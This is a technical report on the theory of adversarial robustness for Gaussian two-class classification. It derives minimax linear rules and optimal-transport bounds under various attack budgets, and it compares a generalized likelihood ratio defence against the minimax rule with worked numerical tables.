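The hard part is to show that the best classifier reaches the limit set by the best coupling. By Kantorovich duality, the lowest transport cost equals the highest value of a related problem, in which one assigns a number to every point of each class, subject to a constraint for each pair. Any classifier provides such an assignment through its counts of 0 and 1, but in general the best assignment could contain other numbers and so not correspond to a classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that 0s and 1s are sufficient here and constructed a classifier from them. They note that for a finite set of observations, this result is essentially the König-Egerváry theorem on the largest matching in a two-sided graph.

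Applying Theorem 1 directly to the Gaussian problem would require searching through all couplings or all classifiers. Instead, it is enough to find one coupling and one classifier that give the same value on both sides of the inequality above, because both must then be optimal.

Bhagoji and colleagues use a coupling they call "translate and pair in place". It shifts the plus class by −z and the minus class by z, so that their means become g(μ) and −g(μ). Where the shifted densities overlap, it pairs plus-class and minus-class observations that have landed on the same point. The members of each such pair are indistinguishable, so the pair's charge is 0. These pairs contain a share 2Q(‖g(μ)‖₂/σ) of each class. Even if every other pair has a charge of 1, the average charge is at most 1 − 2Q(‖g(μ)‖₂/σ). The minimax rule's robust error makes the left side of the inequality equal to the same number.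 In the ten-coordinate example, the coupling pairs about 4.6% of each class at zero charge. At least one member of each of these pairs causes an error, so no classifier can have a robust error below 2.3%.

This equality is the l-infinity case of Theorem 2, which also covers correlated noise and other attack budgets. In general, one divides the template into a part that the adversary can remove within the budget and a remainder that is as short as possible relative to the noise. With independent noise of equal variance and an l-infinity budget, one can treat each coordinate separately. The best division then removes as much of each coordinate as the budget permits, so the removed part is z and the remainder is g(μ).

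Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the link between robust error and transport cost. They also showed that an adversary who moves observations by at most ε has the same effect as one who replaces each class's distribution with another within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε. Two distributions are within this distance when one can be turned into the other without moving any observation by more than ε. The bounded attack therefore corresponds to a neighbourhood of distributions, as in Huber's tests, but one defined by a distance that suits the attack.

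In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that, for two classes in ordinary d-dimensional space, the game between adversary and classifier has a saddle point. The optimal robust error equals the error of the best test between two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, which correspond to Huber's least favourable pair. In the present problem, these are the Gaussians with means g(μ) and −g(μ).

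Pydi and Jog also repaired a gap in the definition of robust error, which is the probability of the set of observations from which the adversary can reach a wrong answer. This set is an enlargement of the set of wrong answers. Even if the original set is a Borel set, the kind normally used in probability theory, the enlarged set need not be one, so its probability may be undefined. Pydi and Jog showed that using the wider class of Lebesgue measurable sets avoids the problem in d-dimensional space. Linear rules never had this problem, because enlarging a half-space gives another half-space.

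### Erasing a coordinate and reversing it

Two attacks do the greatest possible damage to the minimax rule. The attack in the proof subtracts z under the plus class. It shifts large coordinates by the full ε, but shifts a coordinate smaller than ε only enough to bring its mean to zero. The other attack, the full shift, moves every coordinate by ε against its sign. This pushes the small coordinates past zero, so their means have the sign of the wrong class. The minimax rule ignores the small coordinates, so it errs 2.3% of the time under either attack.

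The difference matters when the observer knows which attack to expect. In the ten-coordinate example, the full shift moves the plus-class mean to (1, −0.5, …, −0.5). An observer who knew this could use the same numbers as weights, giving the weak coordinates negative weight. Each attacked mean is then 1.80 from the origin instead of 1, and the error falls to Q(3.6), about 0.016%. Under the erasing attack, the weak coordinates contain only noise, so knowing the attack does not help.

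The following table gives the error of three rules in the example.

| Rule | No attack | Weak coordinates erased | Full shift | Worst attack on this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rule | 0.00003% | 5.5% | 58% | 58% |
| Minimax rule | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Best rule against the full shift | 61% | 13% | 0.016% | nearly 100% |

The erasing attack is the least favourable attack, and it forms a saddle point with the minimax rule. No attack raises the minimax rule's error above 2.3%, and no rule gets below 2.3% against the erasing attack. The full shift is not stable in this way. If the observer reverses the weights on the weak coordinates, the adversary can produce an error of 61% by leaving the observation alone. It can raise the error further by pushing the weak coordinates further towards the right class, because the reversed weights count this as evidence for the wrong one.

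Puranik and colleagues correctly describe the full shift as one of several worst attacks on the minimax rule. But in a passage on unequal means, they add that the minimax rule is still optimal for a defender who faces this attack. Taken literally, that is true only when every non-zero coordinate of the template has size at least ε, in which case the full shift is the same as the erasing attack. In their own ten-coordinate example, nine coordinates are smaller than ε, and the best response to the full shift has about 1/150 of the minimax rule's error. The mistake does not affect the minimax rule's robust error or their comparisons between rules fixed before the attack.

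Reversing the coordinates is a more serious threat than erasing them to an observer who also needs a low error without an attack. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues therefore uses a budget of 2η, which can turn the weak features into those of the opposite class, although η would be enough to erase them. Their classifier can't learn to count the weak features in reverse, because it would then fail on unaltered data.

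### The trade-off with the clean rule

The minimax rule has low robust error, but when there is no attack it errs about a hundred times as often as the clean rule, because it ignores the nine weak coordinates in the example.

What if an attack comes but is weaker than expected? Let the adversary shift every coordinate against the sign of the template by an amount κ (kappa), which may be less than the budget of 1 that the minimax rule was built for. Then

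error of the clean rule = Q(5 − 5.2κ)

error of the minimax rule = Q(4 − 2κ)

The two rules have equal error when 5 − 5.2κ = 4 − 2κ, which gives a shift of about 0.31 and an error rate of 0.037%. The clean rule is better for smaller shifts and the minimax rule for larger ones. The crossover doesn't depend on the noise level σ, because changing σ rescales the arguments of both Q functions by the same factor.

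An observer could also design the minimax rule for a smaller budget, such as 0.25. The shrunk template is then 1.75 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in each of the other nine, so the weak coordinates still get some weight, but less than in the clean rule.

| Actual shift | Clean rule | Minimax rule for a budget of 0.25 | Minimax rule for a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 0.00006% | 0.003% |
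| 0.25 | 0.011% | 0.007% | 0.023% |
| 0.5 | 0.82% | 0.29% | 0.13% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 4.4% | 0.62% |
| 1 | 58% | 26% | 2.3% |

The rule for a budget of 0.25 adds almost no error when there is no attack, and it is the best of the three rules when the shift is 0.25. But it fails a quarter of the time when the adversary shifts by 1. So the observer needs a reasonable estimate of the budget, which the minimax formula does not provide.

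Bhagoji and colleagues trace the trade-off to the different norms that govern the noise and the attack. Coordinates smaller than the budget are useful against noise, but the adversary can erase them. Tsipras and colleagues call such features non-robust, and found a similar pattern in linear classifiers fitted to the MNIST handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to features with little relation to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to features below a certain threshold.

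The trade-off appears only when the template's non-zero coordinates differ in size, because shrinking removes a larger fraction of the smaller ones. If they all have the same size, or if there is only one, shrinking changes the template's length but not its direction, so the clean rule is also the minimax rule for every budget below that size.

### When the budget reaches the largest coordinate

The optimal robust error rises with the budget as the quantity inside Q falls. In the example, this quantity is 5 without an attack and first falls at a rate of 5.2 per unit of budget, the same rate as for the clean rule. The rate slows as the weak coordinates shrink, and they reach zero at a budget of 0.5. From then on, the adversary can only damage the first coordinate, and the quantity falls at a steady rate of 2 per unit.

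| Attack budget | Quantity inside Q | Optimal robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |

At a budget of 2, the adversary can erase the largest coordinate as well. The shrunk template is then zero, both classes have the same distribution after the attack, and every rule has a robust error of at least one half. This is the same attack that Schmidt and colleagues used, except that here the observer knows the template. The formula for the weights no longer helps, but always answering "plus" is a minimax rule, because it is right about every plus-class observation and wrong about every minus-class one, which gives an error of one half. Continuing to rely on the first coordinate would be worse, with a robust error of Q(−1), about 84%, at a budget of 2.5.

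The optimal robust error reaches one half when the budget equals the size of the template's largest coordinate, and it stays there for larger budgets, whatever the noise level. For any smaller budget, it approaches zero as the noise weakens. The clean rule's error reaches one half at a smaller shift, 0.96 in the example.

So a concentrated signal helps the best possible rule as well as the clean one. For the three templates of length 2.5 compared earlier, the optimal robust error at a budget of 1 is 0.13% when the whole signal is in one coordinate and 2.3% when there is one strong coordinate and nine weak ones. It is 50% when the signal is spread evenly, because every coordinate is then smaller than the budget.

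## How far the exact result extends, 2019 to 2026

The proof of the minimax rule uses a lower and an upper bound on the error. The lower bound comes from an attack that moves the class means towards each other, since no rule can have a lower error than the best test between the moved means. The upper bound comes from a linear rule that achieves this error even when the adversary sees the noise. Whether the result still holds when the problem changes depends mostly on whether the two bounds remain equal.

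### Other limits on the size of the shift

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the bounds meet whenever the allowed shifts form a convex set that is symmetric about zero. This covers an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an l2 budget, which limits the length of the shift. The adversary divides the template into two parts,

μ = z + y

where z is an allowed shift and the remainder y is as short as possible. With independent noise of equal variance, the optimal robust error is Q(‖y‖₂/σ), and the minimax rule uses y as its weights.

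As in the l-infinity proof, the adversary can subtract z under the plus class and add it under the minus class. The means are then y and −y, which gives the lower bound. The rule with weights y attains this bound because z is the worst shift against that rule, by the convexity argument for the closest pair of means.

The worst-case errors found earlier for the ten-coordinate example, where the distortion was fixed in advance, therefore also hold against a noise-aware adversary.

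Under an l2 budget ε < ‖μ‖₂, the rule that is optimal without an attack is also minimax, so preparing for an attack does not increase the observer's error when there is none. The optimal robust error is Q((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ).

An l1 budget has the opposite effect to an l-infinity budget and makes the template's coordinates more equal. Taking 0.1 off a coordinate of 2 shortens the template more than taking 0.1 off a coordinate of 0.5, so the adversary lowers only the largest coordinate until it equals the next largest. With an l1 budget of 2 in the ten-coordinate example, the adversary lowers the first coordinate by 1.5, to 0.5, and uses the remaining 0.5 to lower all ten to 0.45. The minimax rule then weights all ten equally and has a robust error of 0.22%, against 3.6% for the clean rule.

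A rule designed for one of these budgets can fail badly against the other. The rule that uses only the first coordinate is minimax for an l-infinity budget of 1, but it does no better than chance under an l1 budget of 2. The equal-weight rule errs about 99% of the time under an l-infinity budget of 1.

### Attacks on a few coordinates

An l0 budget limits how many coordinates the adversary may change but not the size of each change. The set of allowed shifts is not convex. If the adversary may change only one coordinate, for example, the average of a shift in the first coordinate and a shift in the second is not allowed, because it changes both.

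Linear rules fail here, because a large enough change to any coordinate with non-zero weight outweighs all the others. Nonlinear rules can still do well. In one example, the template has 101 coordinates equal to 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, the adversary may change 20 coordinates, and the observer takes a majority vote over the signs of the coordinates. Before the adversary acts, each sign is right with probability 84%. The adversary can overturn the vote only if at least 31 signs are already wrong, which happens about 0.015% of the time.

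Moving the means no longer gives a good lower bound either. An adversary who may change 50 coordinates can erase their means, but the other 51 keep their full signal, and the best test errs less than once in a trillion observations. An adversary who sees the noise can do far better. In a single coordinate, it can replace about 34% of the values so that both classes have the same distribution, the average of their two densities. Doing this in every coordinate requires more than 50 changes in only about one in two thousand observations. Otherwise the adversary can complete the attack, so every rule has a robust error of nearly one half.

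### Correlated noise

If the noise in different coordinates is correlated, the ordinary length of the remainder no longer determines the error. Bhagoji and colleagues replace it with a length that accounts for the covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variances and covariances of the noise:

squared distance of y from zero = y·Σ⁻¹y

The optimal robust error is Q of the square root of the smallest value the adversary can reach, and the minimax weights are Σ⁻¹y. For an l-infinity budget, the adversary minimises a quadratic function over a box. This quadratic programme is easy to solve numerically, but there is usually no formula that treats each coordinate separately.

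Two coordinates are enough to show the difference. Let the template be (2, 0.5), the budget 1, both variances 1 and the correlation 0.5. Then

squared distance = (y₁² − y₁y₂ + y₂²) / 0.75

If the adversary lowers the first coordinate to 1 and reduces the second to 0, the remainder is (1, 0), at squared distance 1.33. Leaving the second coordinate at 0.5 is better for the adversary, because (1, 0.5) is at squared distance 1. The optimal robust error is therefore Q(1), about 16%.

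The adversary does better to leave a remainder of (1, 0.5) than to erase the second coordinate's mean. Noise that raises the first coordinate by 1 raises the second by 0.5 on average. The remainder has the same proportions, so once the observer knows the first coordinate, the second adds no information about the class. If the adversary erased the second coordinate's mean, that coordinate would be pure noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The observer could then subtract some of it from the first coordinate and get a cleaner reading.

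| Rule | Weights, up to scale | Error without an attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rule for this noise | (3.5, −1) | 1.9% | 26% |
| Shrink each coordinate, then correct for the correlation | (2, −1) | 2.2% | 39% |
| Minimax rule | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 16% |

The second rule applies the white-noise recipe first and then accounts for the correlation. It has a higher robust error than the clean rule because the adversary can exploit the large negative weight on the second coordinate.

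### Unequal priors

Now let the plus class have prior probability π, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π) be the logarithm of the prior odds of minus against plus. With independent noise, the minimax rule keeps its weights and moves its threshold. It answers "plus" when

g(μ)·X > σ²q/2

The earlier proof needs almost no change. This test is the best possible one for distinguishing the two means after the adversary has moved them to g(μ) and −g(μ). The worst shift against it lowers the plus-class sum by exactly as much as that attack does, so the test's robust error equals the lower bound.

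In the ten-coordinate example with an l-infinity budget of 1, suppose 90% of observations come from the minus class. The observer should answer "plus" only if the first coordinate exceeds about 0.27. This rule has a robust error of 1.2%, compared with 2.3% for a threshold of zero and 10% for always answering "minus".

Dobriban and colleagues state a weaker result for l-infinity attacks. In the February 2022 version of their paper, they prove that the rule is optimal among all classifiers when the template has only one non-zero coordinate. For other templates, they prove only that no linear rule does better. The shifted-means argument shows that the rule is optimal among all classifiers for those templates too, and Dobriban and colleagues use the same argument for a case with three classes.

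Their main result concerns l2 attacks, for which they use a different method based on Gaussian isoperimetry. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when enlarged by a distance ε in every direction. This matters because the adversary in effect enlarges the region where a classifier is wrong.

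The proof takes any classifier and replaces the region that the classifier labels "minus" with a half-space that has the same probability under the plus class and a boundary perpendicular to the template. By isoperimetry, the adversary can push no more plus-class observations into the new region than into the old one. The proof then replaces the "plus" region in the same way, matching its probability under the minus class.

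The two half-spaces must also cover every observation. The proof shows this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which states that likelihood ratio tests are the most powerful. The lemma implies that the new "minus" region contains at least as much minus-class probability as the old one. The two new regions therefore have a total minus-class probability of at least 1, so they overlap or just touch. Removing any overlap gives a linear rule.

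This rule is at least as good as the original classifier both with and without an attack, which the shifted-means proof does not show. The best compromises between the two errors therefore all come from moving the threshold of one linear rule. Dobriban and colleagues plot an example with a template of length 1, noise of standard deviation 1, a budget of 0.5 and a plus class that supplies 20% of the observations. The formulas give these errors:

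| Rule | Threshold along the template | Error without an attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rule | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Minimax rule | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answer "minus" | none | 20% | 20% |

Under l2 attacks, unequal priors bring back a trade-off that is absent when the classes are equally common. The attack moves the effective means closer together, so an observation is weaker evidence and the priors matter more. Under attack, the clean rule does worse than a rule that ignores the observation.

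The isoperimetric proof doesn't carry over to most l-infinity attacks. When sets are enlarged by a box, the half-spaces that gain the least probability have a boundary perpendicular to a coordinate axis. The Neyman-Pearson step requires a boundary perpendicular to the template. Both conditions hold only if the template lies along an axis, meaning that it has only one non-zero coordinate.

Dobriban and colleagues also ask whether a nearly optimal rule must be nearly linear. For a single coordinate and classifiers made of sufficiently wide intervals, they show that the robust error is at least the clean rule's error without an attack plus a penalty for departing from a single threshold. This supports their view that complicated boundaries bring little benefit here. But the clean rule's error without an attack is lower than the optimal robust error, so the bound alone can't show that every rule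 close to the optimum is close to linear.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

With equal priors, the white-noise result extends from Gaussian noise to any noise whose density depends only on the length of the noise vector and falls as that length grows. This includes heavy-tailed distributions such as the multivariate t distribution. The best test between g(μ) and −g(μ) still picks the nearer mean, and the noise has the same distribution along every direction. The minimax rule is therefore unchanged, and its robust error is the probability that one coordinate of the noise exceeds ‖g(μ)‖₂.

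In one dimension, every symmetric density with a single peak has these properties. In higher dimensions, the density of a noise vector with independent, non-Gaussian coordinates generally does not, because it depends on direction as well as length. The best test between the shifted means may then be nonlinear, and an adversary who sees the noise may do better against that test than one who doesn't.

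For classes on a line, Pydi and Jog constructed optimal couplings for normal, uniform and triangular distributions. A coupling pairs plus-class with minus-class observations, with no penalty for pairs at most 2ε apart, and an optimal coupling minimizes the expected penalty.

As an example of such a coupling, let the minus class be uniform between 0 and 4, the plus class uniform between 3 and 7, and the budget 0.5. Shifting every minus-class observation right by 1 puts the class between 1 and 5. Half of the shifted observations then lie between 3 and 5, where they can be paired with the half of the plus class at the same points. Each such pair causes at least one error, so the optimal robust error is at least 25%. A threshold at 3.5 has exactly this error.

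Pairing the observations in order of size, the usual method on a line, would fail here because it would match 0 with 3 and 4 with 7, and every pair would be too far apart to count. Pydi and Jog make the same point with two Gaussians of means 0 and 1, standard deviation 1 and a budget of 0.1. Pairing in order moves every observation by 1 and gives no useful bound, although the optimal robust error is about 34%. The optimal coupling leaves some observations in pairs that are too far apart so that the rest can be paired within reach.

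Their most substantial result on this question concerns two Gaussians on a line with different variances. Even without an attack, the best rule has two thresholds if both means are zero: it chooses the wider class for observations far from zero and the narrower one for those near it. Under attack, the thresholds are at −m and m, where

wider density at m + ε = narrower density at m − ε

With standard deviations of 3 and 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, the thresholds move outwards from 1.57 under the clean rule to 2.24 under the minimax rule. The clean rule has an error rate of 26% without an attack and 40% under one. The minimax rule lowers the error rate under attack to 36%.

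Shifting each class's mean by a single amount cannot prove this, because the adversary moves observations from the wider class towards zero and those from the narrower class away from it, on both sides of zero. Pydi and Jog divide the line into five intervals and build a separate coupling in each. In the two tails, they pair narrow-class observations with wide-class ones 2ε further from zero. Near zero, they pair observations at the same point. The total transport cost matches the error of the two-threshold rule. Pydi and Jog also extend the result to Gaussians that differ in both mean and variance.

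### Bounded attacks as neighbourhoods of distributions

The equivalence between bounded attacks and ∞-Wasserstein neighbourhoods, which Pydi and Jog proved, has a short explanation.

By definition, an attack that moves each observation by at most ε gives each class a new distribution within distance ε of the old one. Conversely, any distribution within this distance has a coupling that links old observations to new ones no more than ε away. On seeing an observation, the adversary can draw its replacement at random from those linked to it, following the coupling's probabilities. A classifier's error depends only on the distribution of the attacked observations in each class, so an adversary that moves observations and one that chooses distributions can cause the same error. The theorem also applies to other loss functions and to any number of classes.

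Other Wasserstein distances describe a stronger adversary. The 1-Wasserstein distance, for example, limits only the average distance moved, so an adversary can leave some observations alone and move others a long way. Suppose that one class is uniform between 0 and 1, the other is always exactly 0, and the budget is 3/8. A bounded adversary can confuse the second class only with values up to 3/4, and the optimal robust error is 3/8. An adversary with the same budget for the average can halve every value in the uniform class and spread the other class evenly between 0 and 1/2. The average movement is only 1/4 in each class, but the classes become identical and the error rises to 1/2. (Pydi and Jog use these distributions with a printed budget of 3/4, at which the bounded adversary could make the classes identical as well.)

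They also show that a bounded attack makes classification no better than chance, with an optimal robust error of one half, exactly when the two class distributions are within ∞-Wasserstein distance 2ε of each other. On a line, this means that corresponding quantiles, such as the two medians or the two 99th percentiles, never differ by more than 2ε. Two Gaussians of equal variance meet this condition once ε reaches half the distance between their means. If the variances differ, the gap between corresponding quantiles grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε is large enough.

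Pydi and Jog use an ordinary Wasserstein distance to derive a quick lower bound on the error, but warn that it is often too loose. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the bound is zero or negative until the budget is large enough to make the classes identical, so it gives no information anywhere in the range where the minimax rule is useful.

### Three classes on a line

With three classes, the two bounds often differ. Dobriban and colleagues studied Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line, under l2 attacks. They looked for the best interval rule, which compares a weighted sum with two thresholds and assigns values between them to the middle class.

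If the middle class's interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can get every observation from that class misclassified, so the best rule either omits the interval or makes it wider than 2ε. The best thresholds can therefore jump as the class proportions change. In one example, the means are −2, 0 and 2, the noise has standard deviation 1, the attack budget is 0.5 and the outer classes are equal in size. If the middle class supplies less than about 38% of the observations, the best interval rule never chooses it. Just above that share, the rule assigns it the range from −1.2 to 1.2. Without an attack, the interval would widen gradually from zero.

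For an l-infinity attack on means −μ, 0 and μ, the choice also affects the weights. A rule that ignores the middle class uses the template shrunk by ε, while a rule that includes it uses the template shrunk by 2ε. This is because neighbouring means are half as far apart as the outer ones, so the adversary can erase coordinates twice as large. In the ten-coordinate example with a budget of 0.4, the weak coordinates of 0.5 help to separate the outer classes from each other, but not from the middle class.

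These are the best interval rules, and Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other rule does better against l2 attacks. They prove this among rules that either ignore the middle class or keep the regions for the outer classes more than 2ε apart. They also prove it among all rules when the middle class is rare enough, which with means of −2, 0 and 2 requires a share of at most about 14%. Between 14% and 38%, ignoring the middle class is the best interval rule, but their theorems don't exclude a better rule of another kind.

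The shifted-means proof fails with three classes because the adversary attacks the middle class from both sides. It moves observations slightly above zero up and those slightly below zero down, which no single shift of the mean can do. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three equally likely classes at −1, 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.3. The best interval rule has a robust error of about 56%. But however the adversary shifts the three means, some rule has an error of at most about 49%, so such shifts can't be used to prove that 56% is the lowest possible robust error.

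The isoperimetric proof has a different problem with three classes. It works by replacing any two-class classifier with a linear one that is at least as good on both classes. With three classes, Dobriban and colleagues found a classifier for which no interval rule is at least as good on all three. Its total robust error is 71%, compared with about 50% for the best interval rule, so it is not a counterexample to their conjecture. It does show that a proof would have to compare total errors rather than treat each class separately.

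For means that do not lie on a line, they don't expect interval rules to be optimal at all.

### Uniqueness and randomised rules

The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues guarantees that an optimal rule exists for two equally likely classes under broad conditions, but not that there is only one. For Gaussian classes, the earlier uniqueness argument also covers correlated noise and other convex budgets, as long as the adversary can't erase the whole template. The argument doesn't cover the uniform example, where every threshold from 2.5 to 4.5 has the same robust error of 25% because moving the threshold within that range lowers the error on one class by as much as it raises the error on the other.

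With two classes, the observer gains nothing by answering at random, whatever the priors and the noise, if the adversary knows the probability of each answer but not the result of the random draw. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomised rule answers "plus" at x. A second rule draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answers "plus" wherever h(x) exceeds t. For a plus-class observation, the first rule succeeds with a probability equal to the lowest value of h within the adversary's reach. The second rule succeeds when t is below this value, which has the same probability. For a minus-class observation, both rules succeed with probability one minus the highest value of h within reach. The first rule's robust error is therefore the average of the robust errors of the rules with a fixed t, and at least one of these rules must be as good as the average.

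With three classes, unlike with two, a randomised rule can have a lower robust error than any deterministic rule. Suppose the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9 are three observations, one from each class, and the adversary can move each by up to 1. It can bring any two observations to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic rule must pick one class at each shared point, so it can protect at most one corner, and its robust error is at least 2/3. A randomised rule can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two observations can meet, and choose the only possible class elsewhere. It is then right at least half the time for every corner, which lowers the error to 1/2.

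The same triangle shows why the pairing argument for two classes fails for three. Only one pair can be formed from three observations without reusing any, so counting pairs proves only that the error is at least 1/3. The König-Egerváry theorem makes this count exact for two classes, but it applies only to bipartite graphs, which can't contain a triangle.

With an l-infinity budget, three observations in a triangle don't give randomization an advantage, because boxes that all overlap in pairs also share a common point. Five observations in a ring can. Suppose the budget is 1, with two observations of class A at (0, 0) and (3, 2), two of class B at (2, 0) and (1, 3), and one of class C at (−0.5, 1.5). Each observation's box overlaps only those of its two neighbours in the ring. A deterministic rule can classify at most two of the five correctly under every allowed shift, for an error of 60%,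 while tossing a coin at the shared points again gives 50%.

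## The likelihood-ratio defence measured against the minimax rule, 2020 to 2022

If a defence for an image classifier fails on 40% of attacked pictures, usually nobody can tell whether the fault lies with the defence or the task. In the two-signal problem, one can tell because the minimax rule reaches the lowest robust error possible for any classifier, so any error above that limit is due to the defence. Both the rule and the limit have closed formulas. Without them, one would have to search for attacks by computer, and a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists.

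Defences can be compared fairly only if they are designed for the same attack budget and each faces the attack that is worst for it. The rule that counts weak coordinates in reverse, for example, errs only 0.016% of the time under the full shift but nearly always under its own worst attack.

Puranik and colleagues used the minimax rule as a benchmark for a defence based on the generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT), a standard method for testing hypotheses that leave some quantity unspecified. The test estimates that quantity, here the adversary's shift, separately under each hypothesis and then picks the hypothesis that fits the data better.

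### Fitting the shift under each class

Let the mean of class k be μₖ, which is μ or −μ in the symmetric problem. With Gaussian noise, the most likely shift under class k is the allowed e that makes ‖X − μₖ − e‖₂ as small as possible. The budget applies to each coordinate separately, so the fit does too. If the residual, the difference between the observation and the class mean, is at most ε in some coordinate, a shift can explain all of it. If it is larger, a shift can explain ε of it and the rest must be noise. What remains is therefore the shrunk residual, and the cost of class k is

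Cₖ = ‖g(X − μₖ)‖₂²

The GLRT chooses the class with the lower cost. The minimax rule applies the same function g to the template, before any observation arrives. (Levy's test for an imprecise noise model in effect applies it to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.)

In the ten-coordinate example, with its template of (2, 0.5, …, 0.5), suppose the observer receives exactly the plus-class mean after the full attack, (1, −0.5, …, −0.5). The residual from the plus class is −1 in every coordinate. A shift can account for all of it, so the remaining squared error is 0. The residual from the minus class is 3 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. A shift can account for only 1 of the 3, which leaves a squared error of 2² = 4. The GLRT therefore returns "plus", while the clean rule returns "minus".

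As the noise disappears, the GLRT's error under attack goes to zero whenever the largest coordinate of the template exceeds the budget. A shift within the budget then fits the observation exactly under the true class, but no such shift can match that coordinate under the other class. In the example, the GLRT tolerates any budget below 2 in this limit, as the minimax rule does. Puranik and colleagues point out that the clean rule has a stricter limit, which is 0.96 here.

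### The worst attack on the GLRT

The GLRT is not linear, so the earlier argument about the worst shift doesn't apply to it. In their 2020 paper, Puranik and colleagues had only numerical evidence that the full shift against the signs of the template is the worst attack. The later journal version contains a proof.

Take the plus class and a coordinate with μ > 0. This coordinate adds

D = g(2μ + N + e)² − g(N + e)²

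to the cost of the minus class over that of the plus class, and the observer errs when the sum of these differences is negative. Puranik and colleagues show that D never falls as e rises, by working through the nine combinations of positions that the two arguments of g can take. Convexity gives a shorter proof. The function g(r)² is convex, so its increase over a step of fixed length 2μ can only grow as the step moves to the right.

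The adversary therefore does the most damage with e = −ε, or with e = +ε when μ is negative. This holds for every value of the noise, so a noise-aware adversary again gains nothing over a noise-agnostic one. The clean rule, the minimax rule and the GLRT share a worst attack in this problem, so one series of attacks can test all three. By the same argument, an adversary limited to a smaller shift κ does the most damage with e = −κ sign(μ).

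### An approximate formula for the error

The sum of the differences D has no simple distribution. But the differences are independent across coordinates, so by the central limit theorem their sum is approximately normal when there are many of them. If mᵢ and sᵢ² are the mean and variance of the difference in coordinate i, then

robust error of the GLRT ≈ Q( Σmᵢ / √Σsᵢ² )

Puranik and colleagues verify Lindeberg's condition, which ensures that no single coordinate dominates the variance, and conclude that the approximation becomes exact as the number of coordinates grows.

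Under the full attack, the plus-class residual in a coordinate is N − ε. When the noise N is negative, the residual's magnitude exceeds the budget ε, and the coordinate adds N² to the cost of the true class. If μ is smaller than ε, a shift within the budget usually accounts for the whole minus-class residual, so the wrong class incurs no cost to offset this. The wrong-class cost minus the true-class cost then has a mean of roughly −σ²/2 in that coordinate. If μ is larger than ε, the coordinate also adds about 4(μ − ε)² to the cost of the wrong class, and the mean difference is positive.

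For explicit formulas, the journal paper replaces D by a smaller quantity that is easier to average:

Y = (t + N)² − N² if N ≥ −t, and −N² otherwise, where t = 2(μ − ε)

This gives an approximate upper bound on the error, but it can be loose because noise of either sign in a weak coordinate reduces Y, whereas usually only negative noise reduces the true difference. In the ten-coordinate example, the bound is about 22%, while using the exact means and variances of D gives about 10%.

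### Twenty coordinates close to the budget

In the first of the two settings that Puranik and colleagues test, the signal has 20 coordinates, two equal to 1.1 and 18 equal to 0.9. The noise has standard deviation 1, and all rules assume a budget of 1. The minimax rule discards the 18 coordinates because they are smaller than the budget, and uses only the 0.1 that remains of each of the other two after the budget is subtracted.

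In the table below, the errors of the clean and minimax rules come from their formulas. The GLRT errors were calculated for this report with a refinement of the normal approximation that stays accurate when errors are small.

| Actual shift | Clean rule | GLRT | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 0.007% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 24% | 31% |
| 1 | 63% | 62% | 44% |

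The GLRT's advantage over the minimax rule is very large when there is no attack, and it lasts until the shift reaches about 0.83. The setting was designed to show this advantage. But under the full attack, the GLRT does worse than chance, because the small coordinates outweigh the large ones. The mean difference is about +0.18 for a large coordinate and about −0.14 for a small one, and there are nine times as many small ones. The sum therefore has a negative mean, about −2.1, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

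The GLRT also stays close to the clean rule at every shift in the table, but is slightly worse at all but the last. This setting is therefore good evidence that the minimax rule can waste a lot of signal, but it gives little support for the GLRT, since the clean rule ignores the attack and does about as well.

This is hard to see in the published plot because its logarithmic scale runs from 10⁻⁷ to 1. The calculated errors fit within that range, but curves at 44% and 62% would be separated by only about 2% of the plot's height.

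### The ten-coordinate example

The second setting is the ten-coordinate example with noise of 0.5. The clean rule fails badly here, and the GLRT is a worthwhile compromise between it and the minimax rule.

| Actual shift | Clean rule | GLRT | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 0.0007% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 0.011% | 0.015% | 0.023% |
| 0.5 | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 1.4% | 0.62% |
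| 1 | 58% | 9% | 2.3% |

The GLRT column again consists of calculations. At full attack, treating the strong coordinate exactly gives an error rate of 9%. The plain normal approximation gives 9.9%, which is fairly close given that one of the ten terms in the sum dominates. When the strong coordinate's noise N is negative, the coordinate contributes 4 + 4N to the difference in costs. This contribution turns negative at N = −1, two standard deviations below zero, which is also where the minimax rule starts to err. The nine weak coordinates subtract about 1.1 on average, so the GLRT already starts to err at about N = −0.73, or 1.45 standard deviations below zero. Under the full attack, the weak coordinates therefore make the GLRT err more often than the minimax rule, which discards them.

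Puranik and colleagues describe the GLRT as a "graceful intermediate" between the clean rule and the minimax rule, and the table supports this description in this setting. They also call it "competitive", which is more doubtful at 9% against 2.3%. On their plot, that gap would be about a twelfth of the height.

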